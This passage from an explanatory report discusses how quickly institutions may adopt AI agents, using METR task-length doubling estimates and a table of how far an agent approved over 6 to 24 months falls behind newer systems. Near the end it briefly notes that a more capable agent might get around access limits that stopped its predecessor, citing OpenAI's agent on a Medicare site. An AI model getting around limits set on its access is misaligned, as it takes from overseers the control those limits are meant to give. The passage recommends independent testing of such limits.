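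That jump went fairly well because the technology was mature and doctors were still making the decisions. A similar jump to agents could be more dangerous if offices hand over decisions before learning how the agents fail.

Competition could start such a jump. Sarma and colleagues report the argument that commercial and geopolitical pressure would make highly capable AI spread faster than earlier technologies did. Suppose ten insurers each refuse to let agents settle claims alone until a rival does. For years none does, while the agents keep improving. Then a new firm lets them, and all ten insurers follow within months. Surveys taken before then would have shown no adoption and given no hint of the jump. The insurers might also cut their testing short for fear of losing customers.

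But real institutions differ from one another more than these insurers do, and much of what holds them back remains when a rival adopts AI. A bank still has to satisfy its regulators, and a benefits office has no rival. Long-lived equipment limits how quickly factories and power grids can catch up. People who expect diffusion to take decades also point out that organisations still have to learn from their own use of AI.

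The overhang argument is therefore most convincing for office work, where a better agent could remove much of the cost of integration and reach many customers on the same day. The sudden rise of Codex in OpenAI's non-technical departments shows that a long period of low use can be followed by quick change, at least where the employer is keen. Small trials with real authority and close supervision would reduce the danger of a sudden change more than a ban or a long wait, because they would give institutions experience they could use if they later had to move quickly.

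### An approval that takes two years

Suppose a hospital spends 24 months approving one version of an agent without changing it. METR measures the length of task that AI completes half the time. If that length doubles every d months, the newest systems will be ahead by a factor of 2^(24/d) when the hospital starts using its agent. The table uses the long-run doubling time of seven months and a more recent estimate of about four.

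| Approval time | Factor if length doubles every 7 months | Factor if it doubles every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| 12 months | 3.3 | 8 |
| 24 months | 11 | 64 |

An approved agent that can manage one-hour tasks would compete with new agents that can manage tasks 11 to 64 times as long. Halving the approval time reduces this ratio to its square root, so a shorter process makes the most difference when AI is improving quickly. If the hospital then kept the same agent for three more years, the faster rate of improvement would give a ratio of more than 32,000. That number is not a reliable forecast, because it assumes that the trend continues unchanged for five years.

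Even the factors of 11 and 64 need caution, because METR's tasks are mostly technical and have clearer goals than most jobs. Each estimate also has a wide margin of error, and METR warned in May 2026 that its current tasks can't reliably measure anything above 16 hours. A system that scores 16 hours can't necessarily do every job that takes a person 16 hours. The factors compare task lengths, so an agent that is 64 times behind isn't 64 times less useful. If the hospital only needs help with letters that take ten minutes, both agents may be good enough.

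Newer systems tend to fail less often on a task of a given length, so an old agent is not safer simply because it is less capable. If the risk of failure is constant throughout a task and an agent succeeds half the time on one-hour tasks, its successor two years later would succeed on 94% of them at the slower rate, or 99% at the faster one.

The older agent can still be safer in practice because the hospital knows how it fails. If two years of testing have shown that it confuses two similar drugs, staff can check every prescription for them. A new agent might make a tenth as many mistakes, but staff wouldn't know which ones to check for. The old agent's mistakes may also be easier to spot, since a weak system often fails obviously. This advantage lasts only while conditions stay the same. Attackers can use newer AI to look for weaknesses in an older agent, so an unchanged agent that handles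 messages from strangers may become less safe each year.

The hospital could shorten the delay by approving a set of limits and tests instead of one model. Each new version would have the same restricted access and go through the same tests. If repeating the tests took one month, the approved agent would be only 10 to 19% behind. But a more capable version might get around limits that stopped its predecessor, much as OpenAI's agent did on the Medicare site. The hospital would therefore need to retest both the agent's accuracy and the limits, and have someone other than the vendor try to break the limits.
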